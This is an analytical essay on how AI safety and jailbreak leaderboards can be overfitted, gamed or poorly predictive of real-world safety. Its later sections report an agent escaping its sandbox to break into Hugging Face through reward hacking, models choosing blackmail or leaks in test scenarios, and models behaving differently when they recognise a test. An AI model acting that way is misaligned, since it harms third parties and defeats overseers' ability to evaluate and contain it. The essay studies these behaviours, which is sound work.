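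Under the attack, the error in ordinary scoring grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items. The Ladder's error is at most roughly proportional to (log *k* / *n*)^⅓. Increasing the number of submissions from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the error under ordinary scoring by 10 and the Ladder's bound by less than 1.5.

The margin is hard to choose when violations are rare. In the example with 20 equally safe versions, suppose the first scores exactly 5%. About 70% of the time, at least one of the other 19 would score below 4% and so pass a one-point margin. Requiring a score below 3% would stop nearly all of these lucky results, but it would also usually hide a real improvement from 5% to 3.5%.

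Reusing a test doesn't always do much damage. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore a Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The ranking was almost the same as under Kaggle's own method, because there had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that contestants who use the leaderboard only to check for large improvements are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

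Dwork and colleagues propose a related method, Thresholdout, for researchers who have both training data and a held-out set. If a model scores about the same on both, the researcher learns only that the scores agree; otherwise, the researcher gets the held-out score with random noise added. An evaluator with public and private prompts could do the same by telling developers only whether their private score was close to their public one. This would reveal very little about the private prompts, even after many tests, as long as most developers were not overfitting.

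### New arithmetic problems as a test of overfitting

GSM8k is a public set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured overfitting to it by comparing models' scores on GSM8k with their scores on new problems of the same kind. A model that had learned arithmetic should do equally well on both.

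The researchers, from Scale AI, called the new set GSM1k. Annotators looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The team threw out problems on which the answers differed, which left 1,419 of the original 2,108, and a final audit left 1,375. The team then removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, leaving 1,205.

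To check whether the new problems were as hard as those in GSM8k, Zhang and colleagues showed people four GSM8k problems and one new one, and paid them for spotting the new one. They were right 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier. Two older models trained on data from before GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

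The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on them at almost every size, while the Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. A small drop in a single model is weak evidence of overfitting, because a model that solves 80% of problems has a standard error of 1.2 points on GSM1k alone, but repeated drops across a family of models are better evidence. Overfitted models had still learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on the new problems and still solved more than half of them.

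Memorisation explains only part of this. Zhang and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8k, which should be higher if the model had seen the problems in training. This likelihood had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the drop in score. One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having seen the text, while the Llemma models had seen a few of the problems and hardly overfitted. Developers may have trained on similar problems, or picked the final version of a model by its GSM8k score. Many developers remove copies of test questions from their training data, but that wouldn't prevent either of these practices.

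The experiment tested models from 2024 or earlier on arithmetic, so it doesn't measure how much current models overfit to safety prompts. The leading models' good results may not carry over to safety prompts. Zhang and colleagues think those models probably reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. But more capable models aren't consistently better at resisting attacks, so a strong model that has learned to refuse a public list of harmful prompts might still comply with new ones.

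A similar experiment on safety prompts would pair a public set, such as HarmBench, with new requests on the same topics and in similar disguises. Researchers could check that the two sets are equally difficult by testing models trained before the public set came out, which should fail equally often on both. Matching the difficulty would be harder than in arithmetic, because researchers can't time how long people take to solve a jailbreak, and the same disguise may work on one model but not on another. The public and private parts of FORTRESS would allow a rougher comparison. The private prompts drew less harmful responses even from models released before or around the time Scale AI published the public ones. Researchers would therefore have to look for a change in that gap among newer models.

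### Testing many versions in private

The best-documented dispute about developers picking the best of several model versions concerns Chatbot Arena, where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into a rating that measures what users like and has little to do with robustness. But developers could pick the best version in the same way on any leaderboard that lets them test unreleased models.

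*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 243 models and about two million votes. It found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten in the same period. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to find out what a developer could gain. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

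LMArena correctly objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores for the same model benefits from the noise. The interval of about ±21 points implies a standard error of about 11. The higher-scoring of two identical copies would then score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 more than 20 points too high.

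LMArena has a stronger case against the paper's simulation. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena says the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. That would fit a standard error of about 5 points, so part of the disagreement may be about how many votes each score is based on.

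LMArena also points out that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, which gradually removes the advantage. These votes in effect refresh the test continually. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, every developer may test several versions before release, as capacity allows, and the score of a model tested this way stays "preliminary" until it has enough new votes.

New votes remove the effect of luck on a model's rating, but not any gain from training on the kind of prompts that the site's users send, because new voters would send similar prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in one model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an automated judge, so the result doesn't show that the model's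 rating on the site would rise as much.

Developers also have unequal access to those prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product.

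Robustness rankings can be selective too, as Gray Swan's was in 2025 when it agreed to leave some models unnamed.

### Scale AI's first-exposure rule

By default, Scale AI lists a model only if it was tested the first time its developer encountered the prompts. The rule exists because developers who have already seen the prompts could game the test, although Scale AI's *Leaderboards* claims that the company's private datasets "can't be gamed".

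Test prompts can leak because an evaluator has to send them through the developer's API to test a closed model, and the developer's servers may record them. Harmful prompts are especially likely to attract attention because a safety filter may flag them. Staff may then add them to the examples they use to train the next model to refuse, which could contaminate the test even if the staff don't know it exists.

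Zhang and colleagues faced the same risk when they tested closed models on GSM1k. They believed developers don't usually train on such data, but kept a few finished problems out of the test in case it leaked. The risk is much lower for open-weight models, because evaluators can run them on their own computers.

The first-exposure rule also makes it harder to pick the best version of a model by its score, since a developer gets only one official attempt at each set of prompts. But the developer's next model can't be listed until Scale AI has written new prompts, so Scale AI allows exceptions for major launches when it thinks the risk of overfitting is low. It greys out those models and adds a warning. The old Adversarial Robustness leaderboard lists two models each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which fits the rule only if Scale AI tested each pair at about the same time or made exceptions.

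The rule doesn't cover every leak. Red teamers wrote the FORTRESS prompts by trying them on live models, so several developers may have had early drafts in their logs before the leaderboard opened. Three closed models also act as judges, so material about the private prompts passes through systems outside Scale AI even when the company tests an open model on its own computers. Scale AI has since ranked new models on FORTRESS from developers whose earlier models it had already tested, so it must have changed the prompts, made exceptions or relaxed the rule.

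### Comparing scores before and after a refresh

If a model fails on 4% of the old prompts and its successor fails on 6% of the new ones, either the successor is less robust or the new prompts are harder. Evaluators can check which by running the same reference model on both sets. Suppose the reference model fails on 200 of 1,000 old prompts and 300 of 1,000 new ones. The new set is then about 1.5 times as hard, and the successor's 6% corresponds to about 4% on the old set.

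The reference model has to fail often enough for the ratio to be reliable. With 200 failures on the old set and 300 on the new one, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.3 to 1.8. With 10 and 15 failures, which is closer to the results of the leading models in Scale AI's old test, the interval is about 0.7 to 3.3, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the new set was harder or easier. Using several weak reference models would make the estimate more precise, but prompts that are harder for weak models may not be harder for strong ones.

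Contamination can also spoil the comparison. A reference model with a true violation rate of 10% might score 5% on the old set because its developer trained it on the prompts. It would then score 10% on a new set of the same difficulty, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the new set is twice as hard. A new model that also scored 10% would have its score adjusted to 5%, so it would benefit from the reference model's contamination. Evaluators should therefore use reference models that can't have seen the old prompts. These models also have to stay unchanged, which is easier to guarantee with downloaded weights than with a commercial product that its developer may update or withdraw.

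### How often evaluators refresh their tests

When Scale AI launched its first leaderboards in May 2024, it said it aimed to refresh them "multiple times a year". Its page for the Adversarial Robustness leaderboard describes only one set of prompts, and the company deprecated the leaderboard in January 2025. FORTRESS followed five months later, but its subjects, prompts and scoring are different, so its scores can't be treated as a continuation of the old ones.

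MLCommons also fell behind schedule with its security benchmark. Gray Swan has kept running new competitions, which bring in new attacks. These cases suggest that readers should check the date of the prompts as well as the date of the latest model, though they are too few to show how often evaluators in general keep to their schedules.

Refreshing a handwritten test takes a lot of human work. For Scale AI's old test, people had to write 1,000 prompts and judge 8,000 responses. The first-exposure rule increases the need for frequent refreshes, because a developer that releases four models a year would need four sets of prompts for every model to be ranked without an exception to the rule.

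### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders found many of the faults in earlier safety tests by reading the prompts. Souly and colleagues could count 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in AdvBench because the list was public, and Chouldechova and colleagues could read the supposedly harmful questions about dating apps. Only the evaluator can find similar faults in a private test, after having already judged the prompts good enough to use.

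Developers may also know more about a private test than the people who rely on its results. Scale AI had detailed figures on which kinds of attack worked on which models, but worried that publishing them would help attackers, so it gave them to model developers instead. This was reasonable, since developers need to know their models' weaknesses, but it also gave the ranked companies information about the test's contents. A company that used the figures to train its next model could do better on later prompts from the same red teamers.

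*Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about Scale AI's first leaderboards, acknowledges that private tests are less transparent than open ones and suggests using a mix of public, private and internal tests. A mix seems right for buyers, because a model that does well on public prompts and badly on private ones may be overfitted. But the gap could also come from differences between the prompts, which buyers can't rule out without seeing both sets.

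### Evaluators with customers to rank

Scale AI has earned money from the companies it ranks. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) said that Scale labels data for all the major AI companies, including Google and OpenAI. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal would substantially expand the two companies' commercial relationship.

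Meta's shares in Scale AI carry no votes, according to Axios. Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote on Scale AI's behalf, in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, that the company remained independent and wouldn't give Meta access to its internal systems or customers' confidential information. Scale AI's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that Meta, a customer since 2019, would get no preferential access (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

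Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI, a Scale AI customer, was ending its work with the company within days of Meta's investment. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove that OpenAI left because of the deal.

None of this shows that Scale AI has favoured anyone. Meta's Muse Spark did much worse on FORTRESS than the three leading models, which would be surprising if Scale AI were favouring Meta. But one poor score doesn't rule out bias, because outsiders don't know what score a neutral evaluator would have given.

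An evaluator could favour a customer without changing any scores, by choosing topics on which the customer's model does well or by delaying a refresh until the customer's new model is ready. It could also influence the results unintentionally. A company that sells safety training data may use the same red teamers, or the same ideas about attacks, for its products and its tests. Models from customers who bought the data would then do better on the test than on attacks from other people.

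Gray Swan has the same problem as Scale AI, since the sponsors of its 2025 competition included companies whose models it ranked. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the developers of closed models needs their cooperation, or at least continued access to their products.

### Making private tests easier to trust

One remedy is to publish part of the test, as Scale AI did with FORTRESS, so that outsiders can read real examples and look for faults. A fairly large gap between a model's public and private scores can also reveal contamination. With 500 prompts in each part and a violation rate of about 10%, chance alone typically produces a gap of 1.9 percentage points, so a reader would need to see a gap of about 4 points before suspecting contamination. The drawback of publishing examples is that developers can train on similar prompts.

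Evaluators can also publish old prompts once they have replaced them. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. A fixed release date limits how long errors can stay hidden. To prove later that nobody has changed the prompts, the evaluator can start by publishing a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code calculated from its text. The hash reveals nothing useful about the prompts, but changing even one word would produce a different hash.

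An outside auditor can check a test while it is still in use. When Scale AI launched its leaderboards, it said it planned to have trusted third parties help review its work. An auditor could check a random sample of prompts instead of reading them all. If a sample of 100 contained no faulty prompts, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the whole set was faulty. The auditor should also judge a sample of each model's responses without knowing which model wrote them, because responses to good prompts can still be misjudged. Readers would then have to trust the auditor instead of the evaluator, so an audit helps most if the ranked companies don't pay for it or choose the auditor.

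A sealed test can stop prompts from leaking to the developer through the API. The developer installs its model on a computer system that a third party controls, the evaluator loads the prompts, and only the scores leave the system. This keeps the prompts from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. A cheaper alternative is a contract in which the developer agrees not to store the evaluator's traffic, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply. A sealed test also has to include the filters and monitors that protect the real product, or it will measure only the model without them.

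Sealing the test set keeps the prompts secret, but developers can still enter 20 versions of a model and release the best. The evaluator therefore also has to limit the number of entries or publish every score. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena do both, by setting a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time, and by not letting developers withdraw a score after submission.

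### Why a secret test still goes out of date

Even if no prompts leak, a fixed test gradually becomes less useful. Suppose a private test set divides its prompts evenly among ten attack methods, and a model complies with 10% of the prompts for each method. Eight of the methods then become widely known, and the developer trains the model to refuse every prompt that uses them. Its violation rate on the test falls from 10% to 2%. Meanwhile, attackers have switched to new methods that work 10% of the time. The model is safer against the eight old methods, but attackers who use the new ones succeed as often as before.

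Developers and evaluators often learn about attacks from the same places. FAR.AI took most of its techniques from public sources, which developers can read too. Scale AI's red teamers also used unpublished methods of their own, which should keep a test useful for longer, but others may discover the same methods independently.

A refresh therefore needs new attack methods as well as new wording, which makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose an old reference model fails on 10% of the old prompts but on 20% of the new ones because it was not trained against the new methods. If the evaluator treats the whole increase as extra difficulty and halves new failure rates to compensate, a new model that fails on 10% of the new prompts gets an adjusted failure rate of 5% and appears twice as robust as the old one. It does fail half as often as the old model against the new methods, but current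 attackers succeed against it as often as earlier attackers did against the old model. Publishing the unadjusted rate beside the adjusted one would show both comparisons.

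## Whether rankings predict safety in use

A leaderboard with secret, up-to-date prompts and an accurate judge can still be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Direct evidence about use is hard to get, so an easier first step is to check whether different leaderboards rank the same models in the same order. If a model's rank changes completely from one test to the next, it is unlikely to predict much about use.

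### Five models on two rankings

Scale AI's 2024 ranking and its FORTRESS leaderboard, which Knight and colleagues developed, have five models in common.

| Model | Violations in 2024 | Rank of the five | FORTRESS risk score | Rank of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 1 | 53.86 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 2 | 20.61 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14 | 3 | 50.61 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 4 | 12.96 | 1 |
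| GPT-4o | 67 | 5 | 47.18 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two orders. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite. With *n* models and a difference *d* between each model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The squared differences here are 16, 0, 1, 9 and 4, which add up to 30, so ρ is 1 − 180/120, or −0.5.

A correlation based on only five models is weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation at least this far from zero, positive or negative, 45% of the time. The 2024 test also couldn't reliably separate the top four models, so their order was partly due to chance.

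It could separate each of those four from GPT-4o, so these four pairs are more informative than the correlation. GPT-4o was also less robust than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on FORTRESS, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were too close to rank. The order reverses for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with GPT-4o more robust on FORTRESS by about 2.8 standard errors, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

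The two tests may have used different versions of the models. Scale AI dated three of the five models to May or June 2024 in the older ranking, but the FORTRESS leaderboard gives no dates, and developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The tests also score responses differently and cover different harms, such as hate speech in the older test and weapons in FORTRESS. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have been good at refusing requests for hate speech and bad at refusing requests about weapons, in which case both rankings could be right.

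### Larger comparisons of safety tests

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared far more tests. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured. They checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. Social scientists call this kind of agreement convergent validity. For example, two questionnaires about anxiety should rank the same people in roughly the same order.

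Capability benchmarks mostly agreed with one another on how models ranked. Refusal benchmarks often agreed only weakly, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. This was partly because their formats differed. One refusal benchmark used multiple-choice questions, and its ranking resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of refusal tests in which models write their own answers and a language model judges them. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

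Refusal may not be a single trait, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the refusal benchmarks are badly made. They left out multi-turn tests and tests that need human judges, so their results don't cover the competitions and expert campaigns described earlier.

Rankings agree much more closely when the tests check the same behaviour. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a test that generates new adversarial prompts with a combined score from nine existing safety tests, and found a rank correlation of −0.04 because the combined score averaged different behaviours. The correlation rose to 0.85 when the comparison included only the existing tests that check whether a model refuses harmful prompts.

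Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran three agent safety benchmarks on the same 18 models. The first tests whether a model recognises danger in records of what other agents did, the second whether it resists prompt injection, and the third, AgentHarm, whether it carries out harmful tasks. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm but the second-worst on prompt injection, and it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless.

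AgentHarm results correlated with those from a separate jailbreak test, which also measures whether a model helps a malicious user. The correlation was 0.72 after Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' general knowledge. The 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the correlation is probably real but could be weak.

The work of Wang and colleagues also shows why little can be concluded from the five models on Scale AI's rankings. Across seven models, scores on two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, about a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

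Even tests of refusal can rank models differently if only one of them uses jailbreaks. According to *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Meta's Llama models looked robust when testers made harmful requests directly, but the attack success rate rose at least several-fold when jailbreaks were added. Adding jailbreaks sometimes lowered the rate for Anthropic's Claude models. A buyer worried about careless users could reasonably prefer the ranking based on direct requests, while a buyer worried about determined attackers could prefer the one based on jailbreaks.

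### Whether robustness is just capability

Two safety tests might agree only because both reward more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and correlated that score with results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was high for about half of the safety benchmarks. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report better "safety" scores and present ordinary progress as safety work, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

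Jailbreak tests were an exception. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models were safer. Dziemian and colleagues reported their correlation with attack success, so the table reverses its sign.

| Study | Type of attack | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Human-written jailbreaks | up to 26 | −0.31 |
| Ren and colleagues | Two automated methods | up to 26 | −0.28 and −0.43 |
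| Wang and colleagues, models from 2024–25 | Jailbreaks | 21 | +0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues, larger group | Jailbreaks | 41 | +0.34 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Prompt injection | 13 | +0.31 |

The correlations seem to have moved from slightly negative to slightly positive, perhaps because developers have put more work into safeguarding their best models. But the studies used different attacks and measures of capability, and the change between Wang and colleagues' two groups could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between agents' general ability and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions.

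Developers' choices appear to matter more than a model's capability. Wang and colleagues compared models from seven developers, with at least three from each. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining variation in how the models ranked at resisting jailbreaks. Dziemian and colleagues point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a hard science test, but prompt injections succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

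A robustness test can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. Expensive cars may do better in crash tests than cheap ones, and the tests still measure how well a car protects its passengers. A company choosing a model mainly needs to know whether the model resists attacks, whatever the cause. The correlation matters more to someone deciding whether to credit a developer's safety work, because a better score may have come from scale alone. Ren and colleagues add that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, researchers may do more good by working on one that doesn't.

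A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, either, because a test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero with any other measure.

A bigger problem arises when a test rates a model as safer because it is less capable. Suppose a weak model complies with 40% of harmful requests and its responses include 30% of the harmful content, while a strong model complies with 15% and includes 90%. On a test that scores harmful content, as FORTRESS does, the weak model gets 12 and the strong one 13.5, where lower is safer. The weak model ranks as safer even though it complies with far more harmful requests, and a more capable model with the same safeguards would score much worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but the second-lowest score of the 18 models on the science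 test, so it may have failed at some harmful tasks rather than refused them.

### When a model recognises a test

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. It may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and other researchers have found signs of this in models' internal activity.

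Recognising a test distorts a ranking only if it changes the model's behaviour. For example, model A might recognise 60% of a leaderboard's prompts as tests. It complies with 2% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 10% when it doesn't. Model B complies with 7% in either case. On the leaderboard, A's attack success rate is 5.2% and B's is 7%, so A ranks first. If nothing in ordinary use looks like a test, A's rate there is 10% and B's is still 7%, so B is safer.

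Evidence on whether recognizing a test changes how often a model refuses is limited. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), researchers took reasoning in which a model had remarked that it might be in a test, either kept or cut the remark, and had the model continue. When they kept a remark about a test of capabilities, the model refused 46.5% of the time if it mentioned testing again and 44.9% if it didn't. When they cut the remark, the model also refused more often if it mentioned testing again than if it didn't.

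The researchers warn that this comparison doesn't establish a cause. An obviously sinister request might make a model both suspect a test and refuse, even if the suspicion had no effect on the refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* also cites stronger evidence from 2025 experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered the internal activity associated with being tested and found that this changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

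Recognizing a test does not necessarily make a model look safer. A model might answer a dangerous question more readily if it thinks the question is testing its knowledge than if it thinks a real user is asking. Recognition may also distort jailbreak tests less than other safety tests, because a criminal's jailbreak can look just like a tester's. If a model refuses both because they look artificial, its score is a fair guide to how it would respond to the criminal.

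### From the tested model to the product

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways a product can refuse. The developer's filter can stop a request before or while the model responds, the model can write a refusal, or a second filter can remove a finished response. In its tests, Anthropic's filter blocked 18.6% of 97 harmful requests sent to Claude Opus 5, but only 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. An evaluator who counted only the refusals that Opus wrote would have missed a substantial part of its protection.

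A safety filter's benchmark scores can also be misleading. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters and found one whose accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public benchmarks. The researchers suspect overfitting or contamination. A company that chose this filter for its benchmark score would get much weaker protection than it expected.

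Some filters pass the question to another model rather than refusing it. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and had an older Opus model answer. Leaderboard results for Fable 5 may therefore partly reflect another model's responses.

Most leaderboards don't test account monitoring and bans, which developers also use against misuse. Gleave considers bans weak at present because people can buy new accounts from resellers, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit. If an attacker loses an account every 200 prompts and needs 2,000 prompts to find a jailbreak, the attack takes ten accounts. At $5 each, the accounts add $50 to the cost of the attack. With a $100 deposit, they add $1,000. For a model that costs $58 to break, the deposit would matter far more than a modest improvement in the model's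 own resistance.

For agents, the surrounding software may matter even more. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their attack success rates as measures of security in real deployments, and they recommend restricting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text from controlling them. An email assistant that can't delete anything without the user's approval is fairly safe from an injected instruction to delete the inbox, even if its model would obey. It could be safer than an assistant with a more robust model but no such restriction.

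Products also change after a test. OpenAI updated its cyber safeguards after UK AISI broke them, and a developer might loosen a filter because customers complain. A company that relies on a leaderboard therefore needs to know which safeguards were active during the test and whether they are still in place.

### Comparing ranks with real misuse

The most direct way to test whether rankings predict safety in use would be to compare each model's rank with how often people misuse it in practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "predictive validity" to mean that test scores support claims about future behaviour, and "ecological validity" to mean that they support claims about behaviour in use. A benchmark can give the same score every time without having either kind of validity.

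The correlations above can't show whether rankings predict safety in use, because they only compare tests with other tests. Wang and colleagues state that none of their outside measures estimates harm in deployment. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee safety and that a high one isn't evidence that anyone was harmed.

Gleave mentioned that Google had disrupted an attacker who used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown software flaw. He also cited Cambridge researchers who found that the militant group Boko Haram uses language models to work on explosives and trains its members to jailbreak them. These reports of misuse confirm that jailbreaks matter outside the laboratory, but they don't show whether higher-ranked models are harder to misuse.

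Counting incidents for each model wouldn't be enough, because the number of attempts matters too. If attackers succeeded in 20 of 10,000 attempts to misuse model A and 10 of 500 attempts to misuse model B, A would have twice as many incidents, although attacks on B succeeded ten times as often. The counts also depend on detection. A developer that monitors its users closely will find more misuse than one that keeps no records, and nobody can monitor a model that runs on an attacker's own computer, so a high-ranked model from a careful developer could easily have the most recorded incidents.

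A developer could avoid some of these problems by studying its own models. It knows how many requests its filters flagged and could have people check a random sample of responses, including those to unflagged requests. If two successive models served similar users, the developer could test whether the one with the better leaderboard score also gave fewer harmful answers. Comparing developers this way would be harder, because they would all have to use the same definition of harm and let an outsider check their logs.

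### Attackers can choose the weakest model

Even a score that perfectly predicted misuse of one model might be a poor measure of the total risk from AI. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so overall security depends largely on the weakest advanced models the attacker can reach. If Claude Fable 5 refuses to help with an explosive and Grok 4.5 can be made to help for $58, making Fable more robust won't stop an attacker who can use Grok instead.

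Gleave expects that if every closed model had good safeguards, misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model it tested. People who download such models can also remove their safeguards by training them further.

The argument assumes that attackers keep trying. The same announcement acknowledges that some may settle for something less harmful and others may attract the attention of security staff. Suppose 100 people ask a well-protected model for help with an attack, and it refuses them all. If 50 give up, 10 get caught and 40 succeed with a weaker model, the first model's safeguards have prevented 60 successes. If all 100 know about the weaker model and go straight to it, the safeguards have prevented none. Leaderboards don't measure which case is more realistic.

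Models also differ in how much help they can give. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a study from Anthropic, jailbreaks reduced the performance of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 30% to 40% on average, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting by 0% to 25%, depending on the benchmark. The jailbroken Opus still outperformed an older model without a jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every benchmark. An attacker limited to the weaker model therefore gets less capable help, even if that model answers everything. Safeguards on the most capable models matter most for tasks that no easily jailbroken model can do, and they matter less as weaker models catch up.

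The weakest models can also improve. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models, so that a jailbreak has less to extract. A leaderboard that names the weakest models may help by putting pressure on their developers, whose safeguards limit how much protection everyone else's can provide.

A model's rank matters more for prompt injection than for requests for criminal instructions. A criminal who wants instructions can choose any model, but one who wants to steal a company's data has to attack the agent that the company uses. Replacing that agent's model with a more robust one protects the company, whatever models others use. The attacker may turn to a different company, but a buyer still has good reason to consider its own model's rank.

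### Harm that nobody asked for

Jailbreak leaderboards measure whether a model helps someone who wants to cause harm. An agent can also cause harm while doing a legitimate task. If a bookshop asks its agent to find the lowest price for a novel, the agent might break into a rival's computer to read its price list. A test made up of harmful requests wouldn't reveal this problem, because the shop's request was harmless.

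In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. That same month, an OpenAI agent in an internal test escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gleve called this reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score by means its developers didn't intend. He added that OpenAI had removed the cyber safeguards for the test and that Hugging Face noticed the attack first. FAR.AI had tested a product with its safeguards on against hostile users, so the incident doesn't contradict its results. But a buyer couldn't have inferred from those results that OpenAI's agents would stay within their limits.

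Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the two kinds of safety are largely separate. The researchers put models in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. After the adjustment for general knowledge, the models' AgentHarm scores correlated at only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, compared with 0.72 for resisting jailbreaks. The evidence is weak because it comes from 19 models and the difference between the two correlations is uncertain once the analysis allows for similarities between models from the same developer.

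Some safeguards can help against both hostile users and agents that come up with harmful plans on their own. Gleave has found that even a jailbroken model tends to write about its harmful plans in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch either. A filter that checks only the user's request can't catch an agent's own harmful plan, because the request is harmless.

Testing for overreach is also more vulnerable to a model's recognising the test, because the tester has to give the agent an opportunity to misbehave, which may look planted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports on tests of whether models would sabotage research. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 remarked on possible testing or manipulation much less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models tested made fewer such remarks in general research scenarios than in safety-related ones.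 If two models behave equally well but one mentions far more often that it may be in a test, that model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in use.
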